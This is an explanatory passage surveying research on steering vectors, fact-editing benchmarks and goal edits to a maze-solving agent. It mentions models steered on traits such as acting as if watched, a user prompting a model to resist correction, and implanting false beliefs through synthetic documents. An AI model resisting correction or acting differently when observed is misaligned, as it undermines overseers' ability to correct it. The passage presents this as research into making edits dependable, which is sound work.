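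A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from scores called logits. Tan and colleagues measured a trait by the logit difference, which is the score of the option that shows the trait minus the score of the other option. At 0 the model is equally likely to pick either option, and each extra point multiplies the odds in favour of the trait by about 2.7.

They measured the average logit difference at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and defined steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the results. Suppose the seven averages are −4.0, −3.0, −1.9, −1.0, −0.1, 1.1 and 2.0. Because the strengths average zero, the slope is the sum of each strength times its result, divided by the sum of the squared strengths, which is 14/7 = 2. Each extra unit of strength therefore raises the logit difference by about 2 points.

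In this example, a question with an average logit difference starts at −1.0, which means a 27% chance of picking the option with the trait. At strength 1 it reaches 1.1, or 75%. The same slope changes the probability much less when the model firmly rejects the trait, since moving from −6 to −4 raises the chance only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Steerability measures how strongly a vector shifts the logit difference, so a vector can score well without changing any answers.

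### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues also calculated the slope for each question separately. The slopes varied widely in every dataset, and some were negative, which means that adding the vector made the trait less likely. They call questions with a negative slope anti-steerable. In several datasets almost half the questions were anti-steerable, even though the vector came from questions of the same kind.

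The answer format was part of the cause. Suppose a vector pushes towards the trait with a slope of 0.5 and also pushes towards the letter B with a slope of 1. Questions where B shows the trait then have a slope of 1.5, and questions where A shows it have a slope of −0.5. The average slope is still 0.5, although half the questions move away from the trait.

Tan and colleagues found such biases, although the preferred letter differed between datasets. When the options were yes or no, steering was generally easier towards "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

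This problem is harder than the one with the red square that was always in the upper half of the maze. Varying the square's position is the obvious remedy there. Tan and colleagues had already done the equivalent by randomising the letters, but the bias remained, and they did not find out why.

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports similar failure rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test inputs, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts hardly responded to steering at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always changed the logit difference, but the model's answers often became incoherent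 or went off topic.

### Transfer to changed prompts

To test whether vectors transfer, Tan and colleagues added an instruction to the prompts to encourage or discourage the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put it either at the start of the user's message or in the system message, which is text that the model receives before the conversation. In two of their four tests, they took the vector from plain prompts and applied it to prompts whose user message encouraged or discouraged the trait. In the other two, they took the vector from prompts whose system message encouraged the trait and applied it where the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse. They rescaled the vectors to a common length so that a vector could not do better just by being longer.

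Some settings are harder to steer in than others, whatever vector one uses. Relative steerability allows for this by comparing the transferred vector with one that comes from the new setting:

relative steerability = *s*(*v*) / *s*(*w*)

Here *v* is the vector from the original setting, *w* is the vector from the new setting, and *s* is steerability, measured in the new setting for both. Suppose *v* has a steerability of 2.0 in its original setting and 1.2 in the new one, a drop of 40%. If *w* reaches only 1.5 in the new setting, the relative steerability of *v* is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so *v* does 80% as well there as a vector made for that setting.

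Relative steerability can be high even when neither vector has much effect. If *s*(*v*) is 0.2 and *s*(*w*) is 0.1, for example, the ratio is 2. Tan and colleagues therefore left out cases in which *s*(*w*) was below 0.25. Even so, a ratio near 1 can describe two vectors that are equally weak.

Vectors that worked well on plain prompts usually worked well on changed ones too. The researchers ranked the datasets by steerability in the original and changed settings, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 means the rankings are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

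These figures are encouraging, but they reflect how the datasets rank, not how large the effects are. If every vector lost half its effect on changed prompts, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. Vectors that barely work anywhere also raise the correlation, because they rank low both times. Steerability fell on average when the prompts changed, especially in Qwen, and some datasets did much better or worse than the general pattern predicts.

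Transfer also tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. For each pair of settings, Tan and colleagues compared relative steerability with the gap between the unsteered model's average logit differences. The rank correlation was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen.

Like Shafran and Geva's results, this suggests that an edit may have the least effect in the cases where people most want it to work. Suppose a developer uses ordinary prompts, on which the model is already fairly willing to accept correction, to build a vector for accepting correction. The developer needs the vector most when a user has told the model to resist, which is also when the model's unsteered behaviour differs most from its behaviour in the discovery set. Testing the vector on prompts where the model already cooperates would make it look more dependable than it is.

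The relationship is weak, though. Based on the squared correlations, the gap accounts for about 7% of the variation in rank for Llama and 21% for Qwen. The gap was more closely related to the vectors' direction, with a rank correlation with the cosine similarity between vectors from the two settings of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. A vector can apparently point in a noticeably different direction from the purpose-built one and still have much of the same effect.

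### Is it the behaviour or the data?

Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model. Llama and Qwen differ in size, architecture and training data, yet the rank correlation between their steerability scores was 0.769 on plain prompts and 0.586 on changed ones. They later added Gemma-2-2b and the much larger Llama-3.1-70b, and found high correlations between all pairs of models on plain prompts.

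One explanation is that different models learn similar concepts, and that some traits correspond to a single direction in all of them while others don't. This would mildly support the natural abstraction hypothesis, which retargeting the search relies on. A more mundane explanation is that the questions for some traits are muddled and would produce a muddled vector in any model. Better questions would extend an edit's reach only if the second explanation is right.

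For each dataset, Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, with or without an instruction, five worked examples and an answer already filled in, and tested them all on the same plain prompts. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type of prompt was clearly better than the others. A dataset that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the rest.

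*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis on the same model and datasets, concludes from these results that the problem is how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data probably can't fix it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because all seven prompt types reuse the same questions, and a flaw in those questions would affect every vector.

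The thesis weakens the suggestion that the datasets were too small. In most datasets, a vector built from 150 example pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Tan and colleagues used about 400 pairs for most of their datasets, so more questions of the same kind would have changed their vectors very little.

The model may also matter. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the effects varied substantially across models. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The methods were DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which carry a task that the model has picked up from examples. None of them averages differences between answers to questions about a trait,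 so the results limit Tan and colleagues' conclusion but don't contradict it.

### Predicting success from the training examples

If steerability depends on how a model represents a behaviour, the activations used to build a vector may predict whether the vector will work. Braun and colleagues tested two such predictors.

Directional agreement measures how closely the example pairs point the same way. Each pair gives one difference between activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and the steering vector. For example, if two pairs have differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their average is (1, 0) because the second components cancel. Each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with this vector, which has a length of only 1, compared with 2.24 for each difference.

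The same cancellation occurs in real models. In Braun's thesis, the differences for individual examples were about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest datasets and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, agreement would equal the vector's length divided by that length, or about 0.5 for the easiest datasets and less than 0.25 for the hardest. So even when steering works well, the difference for a typical example points about 60 degrees away from the vector.

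The other predictor is separability, which measures how clearly activations for answers with the trait differ from those for answers without it. Braun and colleagues projected both groups onto the line through their averages, then divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread within a group. If the averages are 2 apart, a spread of 0.5 gives a score of 4 and almost no overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a score of 1 and a lot of overlap.

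Steering had larger effects on datasets with high agreement or high separability, and it moved fewer inputs in the wrong direction. But these results come from one model, tested on questions similar to those used to make the vectors.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets covered personality, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset and layer, they built a vector from half the questions and measured steerability on the other half. The Pearson correlation between agreement and steerability was between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model, so agreement accounts for 40% to 67% of the variation in steerability.

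A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.82. It divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Two more elaborate measures, which describe the shape of the activation clouds, did worse.

The choice of layer could explain some of this success, since the sample contains every layer of every dataset and middle layers may do better on both counts. When Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for layer, the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.57–0.78 for agreement and 0.64–0.79 for the signal-to-noise ratio. These controlled correlations are more relevant to predicting which behaviours will respond.

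Another worry is that a longer vector has a larger effect at the same steering strength, so any statistic that rises with length will predict steerability almost automatically. On the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the signal-to-noise ratio generally predicted steerability better than either of its two parts alone, except in one model. Length alone also can't explain Braun and colleagues' finding that agreement predicts fewer wrong-way inputs, because for small changes, lengthening a vector alters how far an input moves but not the direction.

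To find out why the statistics work, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations that combined one known "true" direction with many sources of noise. Agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.91 with how close the averaged vector came to the true direction. This suggests that steering succeeds when averaging recovers the true direction. But they built that direction into the artificial data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real trait such as honesty has one.

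Geometry also helps when the directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of many separate directions, called features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, strengthened individual features until a model's refusal rate on a set of safety-related prompts rose by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions lay close to those of other features needed less strengthening. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, but no stronger than −0.266 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it vanished in the deepest layer they tested in Gemma-2-2B. The method could roughly rank features by the strength they needed, but could not predict how much each would need.

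Khan and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between directions, since pushing along one also pushes along its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 10 units of one also adds about 6 units along the other. A feature may therefore be easy to steer because steering it changes several things at once, which is a little worrying. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects.

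### What the predictors leave unexplained

A high score for agreement doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In Braun's thesis, adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the example pairs agree much more, yet the vectors steered no better. Agreement probably rose because every pair then contained the same contrast between two instructions, which added the same difference each time. Agreement may result from a behaviour being easy to steer, in which case raising it artificially wouldn't improve steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai also say that their results are correlations and that some unknown factor could be responsible for both agreement and successful steering.

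Separability isn't enough either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that a concept can be clearly present in the activations while the direction that marks it has almost no influence on the output, so steering has no effect. Across 24 families of concepts, steering was stronger where the concept could be read through the same final calculation the model uses to choose its next token. This measure is closer to a causal explanation than the distance between two clusters, but it still describes the concept as a whole rather than individual inputs.

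Predicting which individual inputs will fail is much harder. Agreement and separability each give one number for a whole dataset, so a dataset with a good score can still contain many inputs that move the wrong way. In the thesis, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way even in the six easiest datasets, depending on the type of prompt. Vectors that did equally well on average succeeded on different questions, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated.

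*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether steering will succeed from the model's activations during the first few tokens of a steered answer. The classifier wrongly labelled 20% to 37% of the successes as cases where the steering was too weak. It could warn a user early in an answer, but not before the steered model starts answering.

For objective edits, the largest gap in the evidence is about transfer. Neither Braun and colleagues nor Bhattarai and Alhanai checked whether their statistics predict how well a vector works on changed prompts. Both also used only multiple-choice questions, so their results may not extend to free-form answers. Even if good geometry predicts success on familiar questions, and that success predicts success on changed prompts, good geometry may not predict success on changed prompts, because correlation isn't always transitive.

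Suppose geometry has a correlation of 0.7 with an edit's success on familiar questions, and that success has a correlation of 0.7 with transfer. If geometry affects transfer only through success on familiar questions, its correlation with transfer is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Without that assumption, the correlation could be as low as 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. Geometry could therefore predict well whether an edit works on familiar questions without predicting whether it works elsewhere.

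## Measures borrowed from fact editing

Statistics about a steering vector can't yet show whether an edit transfers, so researchers have to test it. Those who edit single facts in language models have run such tests for years and usually report four scores.

### Four scores for one changed fact

Suppose a language model finished training while Joe Biden was president of the United States, and researchers edit it to answer "Donald Trump" when asked who the president is. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer to question *x* before the edit and *f′*(*x*) its answer afterwards. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

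| Measure | Formula | Question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | average of 1[*f′*(*x*) = *y*] over the edited questions | Who is the president of the United States? | Donald Trump |
| Generality | average of 1[*f′*(*x*) = *y*] over rewordings | Who currently holds the office of US president? | Donald Trump |
| Locality | average of 1[*f′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)] over unrelated questions | What is the capital of Peru? | Whatever the model said before |
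| Portability | average of 1[*f′*(*x*) = *z*] over questions about consequences | Which party does the US president belong to? | Republican |

Here *y* is the new answer and *z* is the answer that follows from it. Locality compares the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, not with the correct ones. If the unedited model wrongly gave Cusco as the capital of Peru, the edited model should still do so.

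### How portability became the fourth score

Papers on fact editing used to report only reliability, generality and locality. None of these measures covers the question about the president's party, because the answer should change, but not to "Donald Trump".

*Editing Large Language Models* introduced portability in 2023 to cover such questions. SERAC, one of the methods it tested, shows why the new measure was necessary. SERAC leaves the original model unchanged and keeps each edit in a memory. A classifier decides whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. With GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, SERAC scored about 90% for reliability and generality and 99.9% for locality on ZsRE, a standard set of question-and-answer edits. On CounterFact, a set of edits that make a model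 state falsehoods, it scored about 99% on all three.

The researchers then added three kinds of portability question to ZsRE:

- Another name for the subject, such as "America" for "the United States". SERAC scored 17.8%.
- The relation in reverse, such as "Which country is Donald Trump the president of?" SERAC scored 1.3%.
- One further step of reasoning, such as the question about the party. SERAC scored 5.5%.

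The paper attributes these scores to the classifier's mistakes and the second model's limits. If the classifier doesn't match a question about parties to the stored edit, the question goes to the original model, which outputs "Democratic".

The researchers kept a reasoning question only if the unedited model could already give the second fact, because a model that couldn't name Trump's party would fail no matter how good the edit was.

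Other methods failed on different tests. Fine-tuning the model on the new fact scored 73% on alternative names, 8% on reversed relations and 1% on the reasoning questions. ROME scored 37%, 46% and 51% on the same tests. IKE, the best all-round method, leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt. It scored 89%, 93% and 55%. A single portability score can therefore combine largely unrelated abilities.

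Locality also depended on the prompt. ROME's locality on CounterFact was about 94%, but fell to about 50% when the researchers put the edited fact before the unrelated question.

### Recent scores

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, wanted to know which layer of a model to edit. They used about 10% of each dataset to choose the layer and the other 90% to test the choice. Each test fact still got its own edit, so the 90% was held out only for choosing the layer. These are their results on ZsRE with R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME:

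| Model | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The overall score is the average of the other four after rescaling. It makes Llama-2 look like a success, although portability is only 0.60.

Choosing a different layer would hardly have helped. Datta and colleagues also edited at every layer, and the best portability on ZsRE was 0.48 for GPT-2, 0.60 for Llama-2 and 0.55 for Gemma.

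Their scores for reliability, generality and portability use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones itself. The score is the share of predicted tokens that are correct, so a portability of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model answered 60% of the questions correctly.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) looks more closely at why models fail to infer the consequences of edited facts. Shi fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on new facts, and the models then stated those facts 97–100% of the time. Shi also asked 213 questions that each required combining a new fact with a second fact. The unedited models knew 86–91% of the second facts, but the fine-tuned models answered only about 30% of the questions correctly without writing out their reasoning first.

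The unedited models got only 51–54% right when they had to combine two of their own facts in the same way. The edit therefore accounts for the drop from about 52% to 30%, not for the whole shortfall from 100%.

Shi also shows how the choice of questions can inflate a score. Fine-tuned models scored 67–71% on the usual mixture of two-step questions. But in 241 of the 300 questions for one model, the answer was the newly taught word, as in "Who is the president of the country whose capital is Washington?" Fine-tuned models got 81–89% of these right. CaKE, a method that adds written reasoning exercises to the training data, raised the score on the mixture to 73–75%, but it did no better than plain fine-tuning on the 213 harder questions. All its gains came from questions whose answers already appeared in its training text. Under any strict definition, that text belongs to the discovery set.

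Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to say the new answer without changing the internal representation that later reasoning uses. To test this, Shi took the activations at the phrase that refers to the changed entity (for example, "the US president") and replaced them with those the unedited model computes when it reads the new name. In one model, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%, so the second step of reasoning still worked when it had the right input.

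Retargeting the search depends on researchers being able to write the target in the system's own format, and this is a concrete case of that premise. Shi's remedy trains the edited model to represent the phrase as the unedited model represents the new name. It scored 62–71% on the 213 questions, higher than the unedited models scored with their own facts. The result is striking, but so far it comes only from the paper that proposes the method.

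Locality was worst for closely related facts. After plain fine-tuning, the models kept 65–83% of their previously correct answers to unrelated questions, but only 26–42% of those about the same relation with another subject. In the running example, an edited model would be much more likely to start getting the president of France wrong than the capital of Peru.

More varied training data can lead a model to use an edited fact in more tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Edits with AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, generally did not affect the model's answers on such tasks. Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true often did, and the variety of the documents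 was a main reason. However, a model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### How standard tests flatter an edit

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on ordinary questions that a model had previously got wrong. After editing, the model answered 38.5% correctly on average, compared with about 96% under the usual protocol. Scores on the ZsRE benchmark fell to 44% when the researchers tested the same edits more realistically, so harder questions were not the main cause of the drop.

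Much of the gap came from teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer's earlier words as it predicts the next one, and from cutting off the answer once it was as long as the correct one. An edited model that replies "Donald Trump Donald Trump Donald Trump" passes if the program checks only the first two words. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B finish its answers, ROME's success on plain questions fell from 95% to 48%. They also made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, as someone might to keep it up to date. Fine-tuning then had a success rate of 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 9%.

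Another test checks whether the model has learned the fact or merely an association between two names. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models with sentences like "The president of the US is Trump" and then had them complete "The president of the US is not". After editing with each of nine methods, Llama-3-8B still gave the edited answer in 52–89% of cases on three of four datasets. The paper reports that every method collapsed on all four, but its figures for the fourth are only 4–8%. The evidence is stronger in the reverse test, where the researchers taught the model what something was *not*. It often gave that answer when asked what the thing was, in 34–56% of cases even on the fourth dataset.

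On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer 93% of the time after edits with MEMIT, a version of ROME that edits many facts at once. When asked whether the same edited statements were true or false, it judged them true only 37% of the time.

Locality scores can mislead as well. The formula above compares the model before and after the edit, but many papers instead check the edited model's answers against a reference answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the strength of the method's protection for other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. A common locality score ranged only from 87.1% to 89.7%, while the share of unrelated questions on which the edited and unedited models had the same most probable next token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. This new measure counts a harmless change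 of opening word as damage, but it ranked ten editing methods in much the same order on two datasets, while the usual scores ranked them almost at random.

The result also depends on which cases count. The RippleEdits benchmark, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it, scores consequences only for edits that first pass a check. If a method installs 40 of 100 facts and gets the consequences right for 30 of those, it scores 75%, although only 30% of the attempted edits fully succeeded. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), a paper on multi-step questions, counts a model as correct if it gives the updated answer a higher probability than the old one, even if the model would generate a different answer.

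### From presidents to gems

A hypothetical agent moves through a grid of rooms with doors, keys and lava. Training rewarded it for collecting coins, and researchers have found an edit that is supposed to make it collect gems instead. The discovery set is thirty layouts in which coins and gems lie in open rooms.

| Measure | Situation | Behaviour that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The thirty discovery layouts | The agent goes to the gem |
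| Generality | New layouts with open rooms | The agent goes to the gem |
| Locality | Levels with an exit but no coins or gems | The agent leaves as quickly as before and still avoids lava |
| Portability | The gem is in a locked room and the key is elsewhere | The agent fetches the key, then the gem |

Portability should also cover steps that the agent no longer needs. For example, if a second key opens only the coin room, the edited agent should leave that key where it is.

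The locked room test needs the same check as the question about the president's party. Researchers should first put a coin behind the door and count how often the unedited agent fetches the key. If it does so in 90 of 100 trials and the edited agent does so for a gem in only 12, the edit doesn't carry over to the locked room. If the unedited agent fetches the key in only 15, a result of 12 is little evidence against the edit. The transfer score makes a similar comparison by measuring an edit's effect as a share of the achievable change.

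As in fact editing, tests can make an edit look more successful than it is. Checking only the agent's next move from each square on the correct route would be a form of teacher forcing. An agent that makes the right move 95% of the time completes a 20-move route without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), though a maze agent can often recover from an error. Ending the trial when the agent touches the gem would also hide whether it then goes back to collecting coins.

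An average over the four measures is a poor summary. Here are invented scores for two edits to the gem agent, in per cent:

| | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 100 | 98 | 98 | 8 | 76 |
| Edit B | 78 | 76 | 76 | 74 | 76 |

Edit A works very well when there are no locked doors but almost always fails when there are. Edit B fails about a quarter of the time in every setting. Someone testing whether the agent has a new goal should be more interested in B. Pooling the trials would hide this difference even more. With 900 trials in new open layouts and 100 with locked doors, A would score 89% and B 76%.

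Averaging reliability and locality can also hide the failure of real edits. In Yang and colleagues' test with 1,000 successive edits, a method called GRACE had perfect locality but only about 2% reliability. Its average was 51%, compared with 50% for an edit that does nothing.

### Where the comparison with facts breaks down

Most people can agree on what follows from a changed fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who the musician Prince's sibling is. The model's answer about the sibling's profession must then change, but its answer about who Prince's mother is must stay the same. A researcher can write test questions like these without knowing where the model will be used.

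Even with facts, it can be unclear what an edit implies, such as whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues dealt with such questions by writing several paragraphs about a world in which each false claim was true.

The consequences of a goal depend on the environment. An agent that wants gems needs to fetch a key only if there is a locked door. The goal "collect gems instead of coins" doesn't specify how much risk a gem is worth, so it doesn't settle whether the agent should cross lava to reach one. It also doesn't specify what the agent should do in a level that has coins but no gems. There may be several equally good routes, so researchers can't mark each move against a single right answer. They could score the outcome, or compare the edited agent with one trained to collect gems from the start. But that second agent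 might have learned the wrong goal itself, as the mouse that ran to the corner did.

Locality is harder to apply to an edited objective. A good edit to one fact changes almost nothing else, whereas a new goal should change which rooms the agent enters, which doors it opens and when it stops. Suppose a perfect gem collector would behave differently from the coin collector in 120 of 200 test situations. If locality were computed over all 200, a perfect edit would score 40% and an edit with no effect would score 100%.

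Researchers need to state the scope of an edit before they test it, by listing what must change, what must stay the same and where either result is acceptable. The gem agent, for example, must still avoid lava after the edit. Researchers who set the scope after the test can explain almost any side effect as a consequence of the new objective. If the edited agent stops picking up food, they could call this damage, or they could say that a gem collector doesn't need to eat in a short level.

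Such a list is manageable for a grid of rooms, but for a language model it requires judgements that people won't all share. An edit for honesty should presumably change how a model talks about its own mistakes, but it is less clear whether it should also change how the model writes advertisements or plays a liar in a story. Two teams that disagreed about this would give the same edit different locality scores.

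## New layouts for an edited maze agent

The scope of an edit is easier to state for a mouse in a maze than for a language model. An edit meant to send the mouse to a particular square should do so whatever the layout of the walls. Mini and colleagues tried several edits of this kind.

Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen versions of the network, confining the cheese to a region at the top right that ranged from a single square to 15-by-15 squares across versions. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the 5-by-5 network. The mazes range from 3-by-3 to 25-by-25 squares and have no loops, so only one shortest route connects any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The game generates each maze from a number called a seed, so maze 0, for example, always has the same walls.

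### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues first ran the unedited agent once in each of 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these mazes, the cheese lay outside the 5-by-5 corner region, and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at what they call the decision square.

Three distances predict the mouse's choice in these mazes:

- the straight line from the cheese to the top right square
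- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances was longer. The researchers combined the distances in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. On mazes left out of the fitting, the regression was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so it made a little over a third fewer errors.

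The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Accuracy falls to 75.9% when it is left out but stays above 81% when either of the others is left out. In their first write-up, Mini and colleagues describe one maze where the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't go two for cheese farther from the corner.

Straight-line distance from the decision square is a strange thing for the mouse to respond to, because the mouse can't walk through walls. An agent that only wanted its reward soon would respond to the number of steps. The evidence for this factor is also the weakest of the three, because it has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, and a regression has trouble separating correlated factors. The first analysis included a fourth factor whose effect ran in a direction nobody could explain. After a reader raised the problem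 of correlated factors, the team concluded that the fourth factor's effect was an artefact. The effects of the other three kept the same direction across 2,000 random splits of the data, but in a second batch of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance did not always help.

The mouse often ignores real cheese, so even an edit that made it treat an empty square exactly like cheese would fail to draw it there in many mazes. An edit should therefore be compared with what the mouse does when real cheese is on the target square.

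### Copying the cheese's position

The layer that Mini and colleagues edited has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works like a coarse map of the picture. They moved the cheese around and found eleven channels in which the high values followed it. They used channel 55 most.

To check what these channels do, the researchers copied all eleven from a run on a second maze into a run on the first. If the channels only carry the cheese's position, pasting them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, even if the walls are different. Pasting them from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

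Across 200 mazes, pasting changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The 11% suggests that the channels carry a little information besides the cheese's position. The edit may also have worked in the other 60% of cases with different positions, because the mouse should make the same move if both positions lie down the same corridor. Judging the 40% would require knowing how often moving the real cheese changes the move in the same mazes.

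Another measure gave a weaker result. Over all the open squares in 30 mazes, pasting the cheese channels changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26% when the source maze's cheese could be anywhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Turner expected a larger gap for the cheese channels. Averaging over a whole maze probably hides some of the effect, because most squares are in corridors, where the mouse has little to decide.

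When the copied cheese was near the top right, the mouse usually went to it. When the copied cheese was at the bottom right, the mouse mostly went to the top right instead, much as it often does with real cheese in such places.

### Changing one activation

The simplest edit sets one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, compared with a usual value of about 0.6 at the cheese. The activation's position in the 16-by-16 grid determines the target square. A broader version sets one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

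Mini and colleagues measured success with the normalized path probability. For each step of the shortest route from the start to the target, they took the probability that the agent makes the right move. They then calculated the geometric mean:

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

Here *t* is the number of steps and *p*₁ to *p*ₜ are the probabilities of the right moves. Suppose a target is three steps away and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product is 0.216, and the score is its cube root, 0.6. Taking the root adjusts for the length of the route, so an agent with a probability of 0.6 at every step scores 0.6 whether the route has three steps or thirty.

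On 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 for the single-activation edit and 0.695 for the eleven-channel edit. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The network must therefore also track the cheese in ways the eleven channels don't capture, so editing them missed some copies of the target.

The measure can be misleading. Suppose a 20-step route has one fork, and a mouse makes the right move 5% of the time at the fork and 95% of the time elsewhere. It scores 0.82, although it nearly always takes the wrong turning. A mouse that stands still 30% of the time and otherwise always moves the right way scores 0.70, although it always arrives. The mouse's objective makes a difference at the fork, but the measure gives the fork little weight on a long route. The measure also has the flaw of teacher forcing, since it covers only moves from squares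 on the correct route.

The two averages are hard to interpret without the scores for the unedited agent and for real cheese. If those scores were 0.55 and 0.75, the single activation would have achieved 49% of the possible improvement and the eleven channels 73%. If the unedited agent scored 0.62 instead, the shares would be 21% and 58%. Mini and colleagues calculated the unedited and real-cheese probabilities for each square and show them as coloured maps, so their data could be used to calculate a proper transfer score.

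### Targets away from the usual route

The edit worked best on targets near the route from the start to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues measured each square's distance from that route in the first 100 mazes and applied a seven-channel version of the edit. Path probability fell as the target's distance from the route increased.

This is partly because the unedited mouse already tends to follow this route, so a target on it gets a high score even if the edit does nothing. Mini and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the edited probability by the unedited one. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit did help with distant targets, though often not enough.

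To reach a distant target, the mouse has to leave the route to the corner at some fork, but the edit doesn't weaken its tendency to go to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a 2023 post about the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer (the layers that process the maze as an image) have simple meanings such as "go up" or "go left". When the cheese is in the top right 5-by-5 squares, these channels point towards it. When it is elsewhere, they often point to the corner. The post describes the mouse's choice as a sum of competing pushes, with the mouse moving in the direction that has the larger total. An edit to the cheese channels would add to the push towards the target without reducing the push towards the corner.

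In the comments on Mini and colleagues' write-up, someone asked Turner how often he could send the mouse to particular corners. He guessed 50% for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, but the team had not measured either rate.

Informal impressions can be wrong. Turner wrote in March 2023 that the mouse tended to be harder to redirect in smaller mazes. The paper's later measurements showed that path probabilities after the edit fall as mazes get larger. Both could be true if small mazes start with higher probabilities and the edit adds less to them, but a few examples could not have shown this.

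Mini and colleagues also reused particular activations from the first examples in other mazes of the same size. In some of these mazes, the mouse's most likely path did not change.

### Moving a vector to another maze

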